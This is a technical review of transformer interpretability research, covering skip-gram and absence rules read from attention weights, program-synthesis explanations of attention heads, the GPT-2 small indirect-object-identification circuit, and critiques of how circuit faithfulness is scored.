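Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with one layer of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. In such a model, the heads work directly on the vectors for individual tokens. If a text consists of the tokens s₁, s₂, … and ends in b, the score of a possible next token c is a sum:

score(c) = D(b, c) + Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ OVₕ(sᵢ, c)

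D(b, c) is the direct effect of the current token, which can only reflect how often c follows b. The heads supply the rest. OVₕ(sᵢ, c) is how much head h raises or lowers the score of c for each unit of attention it gives to sᵢ. The attention aₕᵢ depends on another table, QKₕ(b, sᵢ), which holds the result of comparing the query of b with the key of sᵢ. (The formula leaves out position and rescaling.)

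A skip-gram rule corresponds to a pair of large entries. If QK is large for "K" and "Israel", and OV is large for "Israel" and "nes", then "nes" becomes more likely when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier. The rule makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset and the tokeniser splits that name. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, or raising the score of a token that had already appeared in the text. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model were copying heads, though Elhage and colleagues caution that no single measure defines copying.

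The tables also revealed errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because its QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither table can represent all three tokens at once. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions, and other heads may partly correct them. Still, anyone who derived rules from the training text would have little reason to look for "keep … in bay", because people seldom write it.

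With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so 12 heads with two tables each have 60 billion in total. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. They see no mystery left in the algorithm, but the tables are far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

Reading the entries one at a time can also mislead, because the rules are not independent. The attention within a head adds up to 1, so a token that draws more of it leaves less for the others. Suppose that the next token should be "yes" if the text contains "north" and "day", or "south" and "night", and "no" for the other two combinations. Adding a fixed amount for each word to the score of "yes" over "no" cannot produce this pattern. The amounts for "north" and "day" would need a positive sum, as would those for "south" and "night", so all four would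 total more than zero. But the other two combinations would need negative sums, so the same four amounts would also have to total less than zero.

A single layer with two heads can solve the task. One head attends to "south" if it is present and then contributes nothing. Otherwise it attends to "day" and contributes "yes", or to "night" and contributes "no". The other head attends to "north" if it is present and then also contributes nothing. Otherwise it contributes "no" for "day" and "yes" for "night". In the tables, the OV entries for "south" in the first head would all be zero and look unimportant, even though "south" determines whether the head's other rules apply.

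### Attention scores and value scores

Friedman and colleagues extended the approach to GPT-2 small, where most heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Instead of tokens, they used features from two sparse autoencoders. One has a dictionary of 24,576 features and describes the vectors that enter a head, and the other has 2,048 features and describes the head's output. They aimed to express each output feature as a function of the input features.

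Two numbers summarise how input features affect an output feature u:

attention score(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

value score(k) = (W_V d_k) · u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of two input features, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the head's queries, keys and values. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to an earlier token with feature k. The value score measures how much feature k then raises or lowers the output feature. The output feature's activation is the sum, over all positions, of the value scores multiplied by the strengths of the features there and weighted by attention. If the sum is negative, the activation is zero.

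If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, in which an earlier k and a current q together activate u. A feature with a high attention score and a low value score produces an absence rule, because it draws attention away from k and may also reduce u's activation. Friedman and colleagues call such a feature a distractor. If a text contains several tokens of both kinds, the result is a counting rule, because the outcome depends on how many there are of each.

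The scores in this example are invented. A text has nine tokens, and the current token is "then". "If" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, a distractor has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5, and every other token has 0 for both. Before normalisation, "If" has a weight of exp(2) ≈ 7.39, the distractor has a weight of exp(3) ≈ 20.09, and each other token has a weight of 1.

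| The nine tokens | Attention to "If" | Attention to the distractor | Total | Output feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "If", eight neutral | 0.48 | none | 0.48 | active |
| One "If", one distractor, seven neutral | 0.21 | 0.58 | −0.08 | silent |
| Two "If"s, one distractor, six neutral | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.12 | active |

In the second row, the total is 0.21 × 1 + 0.58 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.08, so the feature does not activate. Even a distractor with a value score of zero would have reduced the total from 0.48 to 0.21 by drawing attention away from "If". In general, m copies of "If" and n distractors activate the feature when 7.39m is greater than 10.04n, so "If" must outnumber the distractor by more than about 1.36 to 1. The neutral tokens affect how strongly the feature activates but not whether it does.

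### How well skip-gram rules fit GPT-2 small

Any input feature can pair with any other, so each output feature has about 600 million possible rules. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which left 10,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs in two ways. One multiplied the two scores, and the other used a small set of training texts to measure how much the output feature would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly.

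They sampled 100 output features from each of the model's 144 heads. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (beginnings of texts, up to a given token) that activated it most and 100 random prefixes on which it was inactive, using half of each for fitting and half for evaluation. The appendix instead gives 150 of each, split three ways to include a validation set. Either way, the evaluation used 50 active and 50 inactive prefixes. The rules predicted that an output feature would be active if any pair on the list matched, meaning that the current token had the query feature and that token or an earlier one had the key feature.

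Precision is the share of predicted activations that actually occur, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict. How well the rules matched the activations, and how many rules were needed, varied by feature. Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though they do not define a cut-off for "well". Ranking pairs by their effect on training texts gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. The researchers set precision to 1 whenever a list of rules predicted no activations, which may inflate the precision of very short lists.

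Some features needed far fewer than 100 rules. One feature in the first layer responded mainly to "If" followed later by "then", and a single pair explained most of its behaviour. Another responded to texts about cars, with "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" among its top keys. Its top query tokens included "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate", none of which appears in the three strongly activating passages printed in the paper. Rules read from weights can thus include combinations that the head would respond to but are absent from its most typical texts.

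Later layers had lower scores and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may be part of the reason. Rules from later layers are also harder to read, because their input features themselves need explaining, whereas in the first layer one can translate each input feature into the tokens that activate it and read the rule as a pattern of words. Even in the first layer, the extracted rules end at an output feature, because the researchers did not work out which tokens that feature makes more likely. The rules therefore have the form "Vancouver … speaks" leading to a numbered feature rather than to "English".

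The full description is also too long for anyone to read. The 144 heads have about 295,000 output features, so at 100 rules per feature, a complete list could contain 29 million rules, though that is still much smaller than the tables of token pairs.

### What the strongest activations leave out

The choice of test prefixes made a good fit easier to achieve. All the active prefixes came from the top of the activation range, so the test does not show whether the rules predict moderate or weak activations. Scoring each prefix as active or inactive also discards differences in strength, which matter most for counting rules.

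The inactive prefixes were a random sample, so few of them would have resembled the active ones. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. If a rule is too broad, such as one that covers every web address when the feature responds to only some, the sample will contain few of the texts that would reveal the error.

Equal numbers of active and inactive prefixes are also unlike ordinary text, where most features are inactive most of the time. Suppose that a set of rules detects 90 per cent of a feature's activations and wrongly predicts an activation on 5 per cent of inactive prefixes. On a balanced test its precision is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95 per cent. If the feature is active on only 1 per cent of prefixes in ordinary text, then out of 10,000 prefixes the rules correctly predict 90 activations and wrongly predict 495, so their precision falls to 15 per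 cent. (These are invented figures; the paper does not report performance on ordinary text.)

The scoring also predicted an activation whenever the text contained a single matching pair, even if distractors competed for attention. The estimate of about 100 rules per feature therefore applies only to skip-gram rules, and the experiments do not show how much adding absence and counting rules would improve the predictions.

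### Distractors

Friedman and colleagues give three figures for how common absence rules are. The abstract reports them in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer, the introduction in over a third of skip-gram features, and the results section in a majority. The appendix explains most of the difference by showing that the share rises with depth. The two lower figures describe the first layer, and the majority describes the whole model. The lower figures are loosely worded but compatible, since both are minimums.

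The researchers got all three figures by reading weights. For each output feature, they took its top key and query pair and looked for another key feature with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. Checking only one pair could miss distractors that affect other pairs. But the search covered thousands of input features, only one had to meet both conditions, and the paper does not estimate how often this would happen by chance. A distractor found this way might also rarely appear in the same text as the pair it suppresses.

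The researchers therefore checked real texts and found that between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. The output feature was less active in those examples on average. But texts with a distractor may differ in other ways, so the researchers also inserted distractors into texts. For features in the first layer, they found the token that most strongly activated each distractor and placed one to four copies of it at the start of texts that contained the pattern. The output feature's average activation fell as they added more copies.

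This experiment is the paper's best evidence that absence rules affect the model's behaviour, because it changes the supposed cause and measures the result. However, any inserted token takes up some attention. In the nine-token example, a tenth neutral token would lower the total from 0.48 to 0.45. Inserting ordinary words would have shown how much of the drop came from this dilution, but Friedman and colleagues do not report this comparison. The experiment also changed only the text, not the model's internals, so it tested the rule's prediction without isolating the step inside the head.

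One of their examples is a first-layer feature that activates on "com" in web addresses, where the key is "://". The feature does not activate if "twitter" appears in the address. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" appears to suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

There is less evidence for counting rules. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few examples in GPT-2 small, including a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times, but did not estimate how common such rules are. A head can count by using a particular token as a sink that absorbs attention by default. In a construction from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a head starts with all its attention on the last line break, and each later token takes a small share α. After j tokens, the line break has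 1 − αj of the attention, so with α = 0.05 it has half after ten tokens. The paper also describes real heads that use line breaks as sinks, each specialised for a different distance. No single pair of tokens determines the output of such a head, so a list of skip-grams describes it poorly.

### Descriptions written from example texts

The usual way to interpret a feature is to read the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 by having a language model write the descriptions. Friedman and colleagues consider such descriptions subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate, based on tests by Jing Huang and colleagues from the same year. They add that the texts can create an illusion of meaning if they are not varied enough.

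The Twitter feature shows why absence rules are particularly hard to find from examples. Its strongest examples are web addresses, so a person or a language model would probably describe it as a feature for the ends of web addresses. None of those examples contains "twitter", but they also lack countless other words, and nothing in them indicates which absence matters. Checking inactive texts can reveal an exception, but only if someone has some idea of which texts to check. The weights suggest candidates, which is an advantage over summaries of examples, even though the formal test of skip-gram rules also drew its active prefixes from the strongest activations.

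In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object to descriptions from examples for a different reason, which is that even an accurate summary of when a feature is active does not show what would change without the feature. They read this from the weights by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for tokens. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the highest-scoring tokens included "freezer", "ice", "cold" and "refrigeration". The rules for GPT-2 small do not include the tokens that a feature makes more likely, and this method could supply them.

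Reading rules from attention weights works for only some features. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features met this standard in the versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. These shares depend on cut-offs the researchers chose after inspecting features, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cut-offs.

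They then removed individual semantic features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text that activated it most. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of matched size did. The non-semantic features may have roles that a list of tokens can't reveal, such as changing which tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng measure this effect using the next layer's query and key weights, in a calculation similar to an attention score.

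Interventions can also correct rules inferred from features alone. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study how Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They found features for singular nouns and for plural nouns, which suggests one rule for each. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, but similar interventions on the singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If so, a better rule is that the model produces a singular verb when plural features are absent. Some of the features that marked plural nouns also had no effect on the verb, so a rule built from all of them would include some that are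 irrelevant to verb choice.

### From single heads to whole models

An attention rule describes one head, and Friedman and colleagues assume that a single feature at each position decides whether it applies. But many features are active at once, and every query feature interacts with every key feature. With 20 active features at each of two positions, the attention between those positions depends on 400 scores. The features for "if" and "then" might increase the attention between the two words, while features that encode their positions reduce it when the words are far apart. Whether the rule holds would then depend on the balance between these effects.

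The search also assumes that the same feature draws attention and affects the output. A head that responds to an adjective immediately before the current token would violate this assumption, because position features would determine where it attends and meaning features would determine what it contributes. Ranking pairs by the product of the two scores could miss both kinds of feature.

Better units of analysis might help with some of these problems. Friedman and colleagues suggest training autoencoders on queries and keys, or fitting input and output features together to get shorter rules. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights themselves into components and examines how the query and key components interact. In one pair, the key component responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks, and the pair seems to direct attention to these tokens in most heads of a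 layer, over distances that vary by head. A list that treats each head separately would contain many versions of what may be a single rule.

Combining rules across layers is also difficult. If a second-layer rule uses features that first-layer rules produce, substituting those rules into it gives a longer pattern over tokens, such as "a … b … c, so d becomes more likely". If an output feature has 100 rules, and each key and query feature in them has 100 rules of its own, full substitution gives a million combinations. Friedman and colleagues describe this procedure for models without feed-forward layers. Ignoring those layers in a normal transformer would make the description approximate and incomplete. Circuit methods that trace features through whole models include feed-forward layers, but many take as given the attention pattern that these rules are meant to explain.

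Lists of rules may describe some attention heads better than others. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a transformer with two layers of attention and no feed-forward layers. They estimated each head's complexity from how much the model's loss changed under small changes to the head's weights. The more complex heads in the second layer tended to memorise more n-grams and skip-grams, while the less complex ones, including induction heads, followed simple procedures. A long list of rules could suit a head that has memorised many patterns, but a short program would better describe an induction head. Wang and colleagues also found evidence that heads in both layers jointly predict some of the longer patterns, which rules for individual heads would not capture.

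### Programs in place of attention patterns

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) show a language model examples of where an attention head attends and ask it to write a Python program that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. The models they study include GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights, and a Llama model with 3 billion. They score each program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted attention for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger values. If a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to one token and 20 per cent to another, a program that assigns everything to the first token scores 0.8 / 1.2, or 67 per cent.

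The main text gives average scores of 69 per cent for GPT-2 small, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for the Llama model when each head is matched with the best program from the whole collection. An appendix gives 61 and 67 per cent for GPT-2 small and TinyLlama without explaining the difference. The appendix also describes the Llama model's scores as moderate next to the close matches in GPT-2 small, so the claim that larger models are easier to describe is doubtful. For 96 per cent of heads in GPT-2 small and almost all in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the programs are generic, and a substantial fraction of GPT-2 small's heads match programs that mostly attend to the first token of the text.

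Unlike a list of skip-grams, a program can replace a head's attention pattern while the model runs. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the patterns of a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, average perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent. When they used programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000 per cent after only 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads did little harm to performance. They interpret this to mean that the programs capture the role of those heads almost completely.

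That interpretation is too strong for the smaller models. Deleting heads had nearly the same effect on the benchmarks as replacing them with programs, until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 small and about a third in TinyLlama. If the model can do without a head, successfully replacing it is weak evidence that the program matches what the head does. Perplexity gives stronger evidence. On that measure, programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement in GPT-2 small and the Llama model, and in TinyLlama once more than about a quarter of heads had been replaced.

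Hayes and colleagues also found that programs generally matched GPT-2 small's later layers more easily than its earlier ones, the reverse of the trend for skip-gram rules. Both results can hold because the two methods predict different things. A program predicts only where a head attends, and the model's own weights still determine what the head contributes. A skip-gram rule has to predict whether an output feature is active, which depends on both where the head attends and what it contributes. A later head might follow a simple attention pattern but move information that is hard to describe.

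## Testing circuits by intervention

A program that imitates one head's attention pattern explains a single part of a model, whereas a circuit is a claim about a whole behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. The most studied example in a language model is the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Later studies follow much the same procedure, and critics of the procedure were still using this circuit as a test case in 2026.

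### Choosing between two names

Most people would continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, and it scored the correct name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

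A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes, carry out this procedure.

| Class of heads | Where they act | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
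| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to that position |
| Induction | second "John" | attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | attend to names and lower their scores |
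| Backup name mover | final "to" | take over if the name movers stop working |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output. In ordinary patching, a change to one head's output reaches every later layer, so the experimenter can't tell which route made the difference. Their technique, path patching, restricts the change to one route. They ran the model on a reference prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, and saved one head's output. Then they ran the original prompt and sent the saved output only to a chosen destination, while the other heads along the way kept their original activations.

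Patching the path to the final scores from any of three late heads, called name movers, sharply lowered the margin. Patching it from either of two others, called negative name movers, raised the margin. Patching paths to the name movers' queries then singled out four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads. A third round traced the inputs to those four heads.

Wang and colleagues then ran further experiments to show what the heads in each class do. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. The researchers calculated from the weights what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When the researchers patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to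 the first "John" and less to "Mary", as expected from the S-inhibition heads' claimed role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over reference prompts, which used the same template but contained three unrelated names. The averages therefore kept whatever was constant in the template, such as where names appear, and removed information about which names they were. F(C) is the average margin when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) is the margin of the whole model.

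The first test, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the full model's margin of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of that margin.

A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either one alone would pass the first test. Completeness is meant to catch this, by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set of heads K within the circuit,

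|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The last test, minimality, asks whether each head contributes anything. For each head v there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's margin noticeably.

Wang and colleagues encountered the problem of parallel mechanisms when they disabled all three name movers. The margin fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a model so that it learns not to depend on any single part. Including the backup heads made the circuit more complete, and the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But there are far too many possible sets to test them all, and a targeted search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up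 to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original margin. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the completeness test. It passes the minimality test, although some heads contribute as little as 1 per cent of the margin.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers. It missed the model's margin by only 0.1, which was closer than the full circuit came on the first test, but it was clearly less complete. A circuit can therefore do well on faithfulness and still be the poorer account of the mechanism. The results cover only attention heads. The researchers left the feed-forward layers running throughout, and when they disabled every one after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

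The account yielded a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the extra sentence "Mary had a good day" follows, and then John gives someone a bottle of milk. On such prompts the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", and their analysis doesn't cover this behaviour.

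### Scoring a circuit

Later studies usually express faithfulness as a share rather than a difference. One common form of the circuit faithfulness score is

score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average margin, M is the intact model, C is the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose that the intact model prefers "Mary" by a margin of 4, the circuit by 3, and the model with everything replaced by 1. The score is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67 per cent. Without m(∅), as in the simple version described earlier, it would be 75 per cent.

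The score can exceed 100 per cent if the discarded parts reduced the model's preference for the right answer, as negative name movers do. It falls below zero if the circuit does worse than no circuit. Because m is an average, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the intact model has a margin of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has margins of 7 and 1, the circuit gets a perfect score although its margin is off by 3 on each prompt.

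### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand is laborious, so researchers have tried to automate it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and feed-forward layers and whose connections are the possible flows of information between them. At this level of detail, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. The researcher then collects prompts for a task and pairs each one with a corrupted version of equal length, for example by changing the second "John" to an unrelated name. The software estimates how much each connection matters on each prompt and averages the estimates across prompts. Finally, it keeps the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target score, usually at least 80 per cent, on prompts it hasn't used.

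Methods differ mainly in how they estimate a connection's importance. The direct way is to replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the corrupted prompt, run the model and record the change in output. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, does this for one connection at a time, working back from the output. It permanently drops a connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. ACDC needs at least one run of the model per connection. That is feasible for GPT-2 small but not for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which have around a million connections.

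Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections at once from gradients, which measure how fast the margin would change if a signal changed slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted signal − original signal) × gradient

If a signal is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × (−0.4), so the margin should fall by 1.2. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from 2 to 5. If the margin stops falling once the signal reaches 3, it really falls by only 0.4. A refinement called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Other methods, including Edge-SP, use training to learn which connections to keep.

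### Scores depend on how the test replaces activations

All of these searches rely on a faithfulness score to choose or check their results, which makes the score's defects more serious. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
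- whether to replace a component's whole output, one connection, or a complete path from input to output
- what to put in its place
- at which token positions to intervene
- whether to disrupt a run on the original prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two tested their circuits in the same way. Scores changed a great deal when they varied seemingly insignificant details of the tests. One of their cases was the circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues described as a set of connections but tested by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads. This is more lenient than testing the individual connections, because any head inside the circuit can still send information to any other, whether or not the circuit lists a connection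 between them.

The replacement value also affects what a circuit has to explain. Replacing an output with zero removes everything, including constant information that later parts of the model depend on, and can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts, or with the activation from another such prompt, removes only what varies between the prompts. So the circuit of 26 heads explains how GPT-2 small picks one name over another when the replaced components still carry the information that a name comes next. A circuit that had to produce "Mary" without that information would need more parts. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the best circuit for a task depends partly on the test, and they ask researchers to state exactly which claim a score supports.

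Test results also depend on the output measure. The margin between "Mary" and "John" excludes every other token, so a circuit could preserve it while making "the" the most likely continuation. Comparing whole distributions would reveal this change, but it would also penalise a circuit for differences unrelated to the choice of name.

### A higher score for the worse circuit

If the score were only noisy, a better search might still find better circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score can reliably identify the better of two given circuits. They used four tasks with published circuits. Three of the circuits are from GPT-2 small and are for identifying indirect objects, completing a range of years with a later year, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The fourth is for completing the documentation of Python functions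 and is from a four-layer model without feed-forward layers.

They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. On 100 prompts, they measured each circuit's faithfulness as how close its output distribution was to the intact model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong. For the years task, they instead checked whether the answer was a later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

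They first made new circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for parts outside them. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, which they call resampling, the score misranked between 4 and 8 per cent of circuit pairs in the four tasks. Replacing the signals with zeros instead raised the misranking rate on the years task from 4 to 53 per cent. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score did worse by 26 percentage points on average.

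They then compared circuits found by automated searches. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs over the four tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from choosing the higher-scoring circuit.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
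| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Although the misranking rates in the first column look high, choosing the wrong circuit there lost at most 2 points on average, and many of the pairs were close to a tie. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, a single changed answer changes the score by a third of a point on tasks with one answer per prompt. The second measure also used resampling throughout, which may partly explain why scores based on averages or zeros disagreed with it more often. Still, a researcher who relied on scores based on zeros to choose between circuits from Edge-SP would often have picked a much worse one. Misranking was about as common when Geng and colleagues changed the scoring formula to logit difference or difference in probability.

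Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it, and the test replaces those signals, so the circuit has to work under unfamiliar conditions. A circuit may score higher because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model less closely. The researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that the test had misranked and restored the original signals on some of the outside connections. In 96 cases they found a set of restorations that put the better circuit ahead, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so luck may account for some of the successes. They also acknowledge that restored signals can give a circuit information it could not have computed itself. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the possible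 groups of connections was enough, which suggests that a circuit can depend heavily on a few outside signals that the test replaces.

Both of the study's measures compare outputs while part of the model is disabled. A circuit could do well on both without being the mechanism that the intact model uses, so the study shows that two tests conflict but does not establish an error about the mechanism. The study also found, incidentally, that on such a test the published circuit for Python documentation gave the intact model's answer only 34 per cent of the time, and some searches found circuits of the same size that did slightly better.

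### The same task in other words

A researcher who finds a circuit on one set of prompts usually presents it as the circuit for the task. In a May 2026 study, Rai and colleagues tested this assumption by writing several versions of each of four tasks. For indirect object identification, they changed the order of the names, put the sentence in the passive, added a third person, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". For entity binding, where the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must recall what a given box contains, they varied the length of the list and the position of the right answer. The other tasks were addition and continuing a repeated sequence of names. The models were GPT-2 small, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each tested only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

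They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, kept the top 5 per cent of connections, and scored each circuit on the other versions of its task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the target version's own circuit and the gap was larger than chance variation between test prompts could explain. They compared 136 pairs of versions.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
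|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs for indirect object identification transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of eight scored 93 per cent on that version but only 27 per cent when the answer was the last item.

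These results show that a circuit found with one template can't be treated as the circuit for the task without further tests. They are weaker evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. A transfer that works in only one direction could mean that the circuit for the harder version contains the circuit for the easier one. Even in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the two circuits had a median overlap of 0.45, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For circuits of equal size, that means they shared about 62 per cent of their connections, not much less than the roughly 70 per cent for pairs that transferred in both directions. With a fixed limit of 5 per cent, a connection of modest importance might be included in the circuit for one version and narrowly excluded from the circuit for another.

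In a second experiment, they mixed prompts from two different tasks and searched for a single circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequence completion scored −47 per cent on indirect object identification, and the circuit for indirect object identification scored 24 per cent on sequence completion, so neither explains the other task. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 63 per cent on both, as good as the two separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its connections, 39 per cent belonged only to the indirect object identification circuit, 32 per cent only to the sequence completion circuit, and 27 per cent to both. The software had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the score. With plain attribution patching, this effect did not appear in two of nine pairs of tasks.

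Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, it worked best on the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of these, different groups produced circuits that clearly covered different versions, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random grouping revealed a boundary in only two of the seven. On the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It also uses the same importance estimates as the search, so errors in those estimates affect the grouping too.

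### Deciding whether two models share a circuit

Comparing circuits across models requires further choices. Sheng and Fu (2026) examined these choices in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, using transformers with about 416 million weights that they trained on an artificial task. The models read a short logical statement and known facts, then predicted the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof rules stayed fixed while names and irrelevant facts varied at random, so a change in the task could not explain a difference between two circuits.

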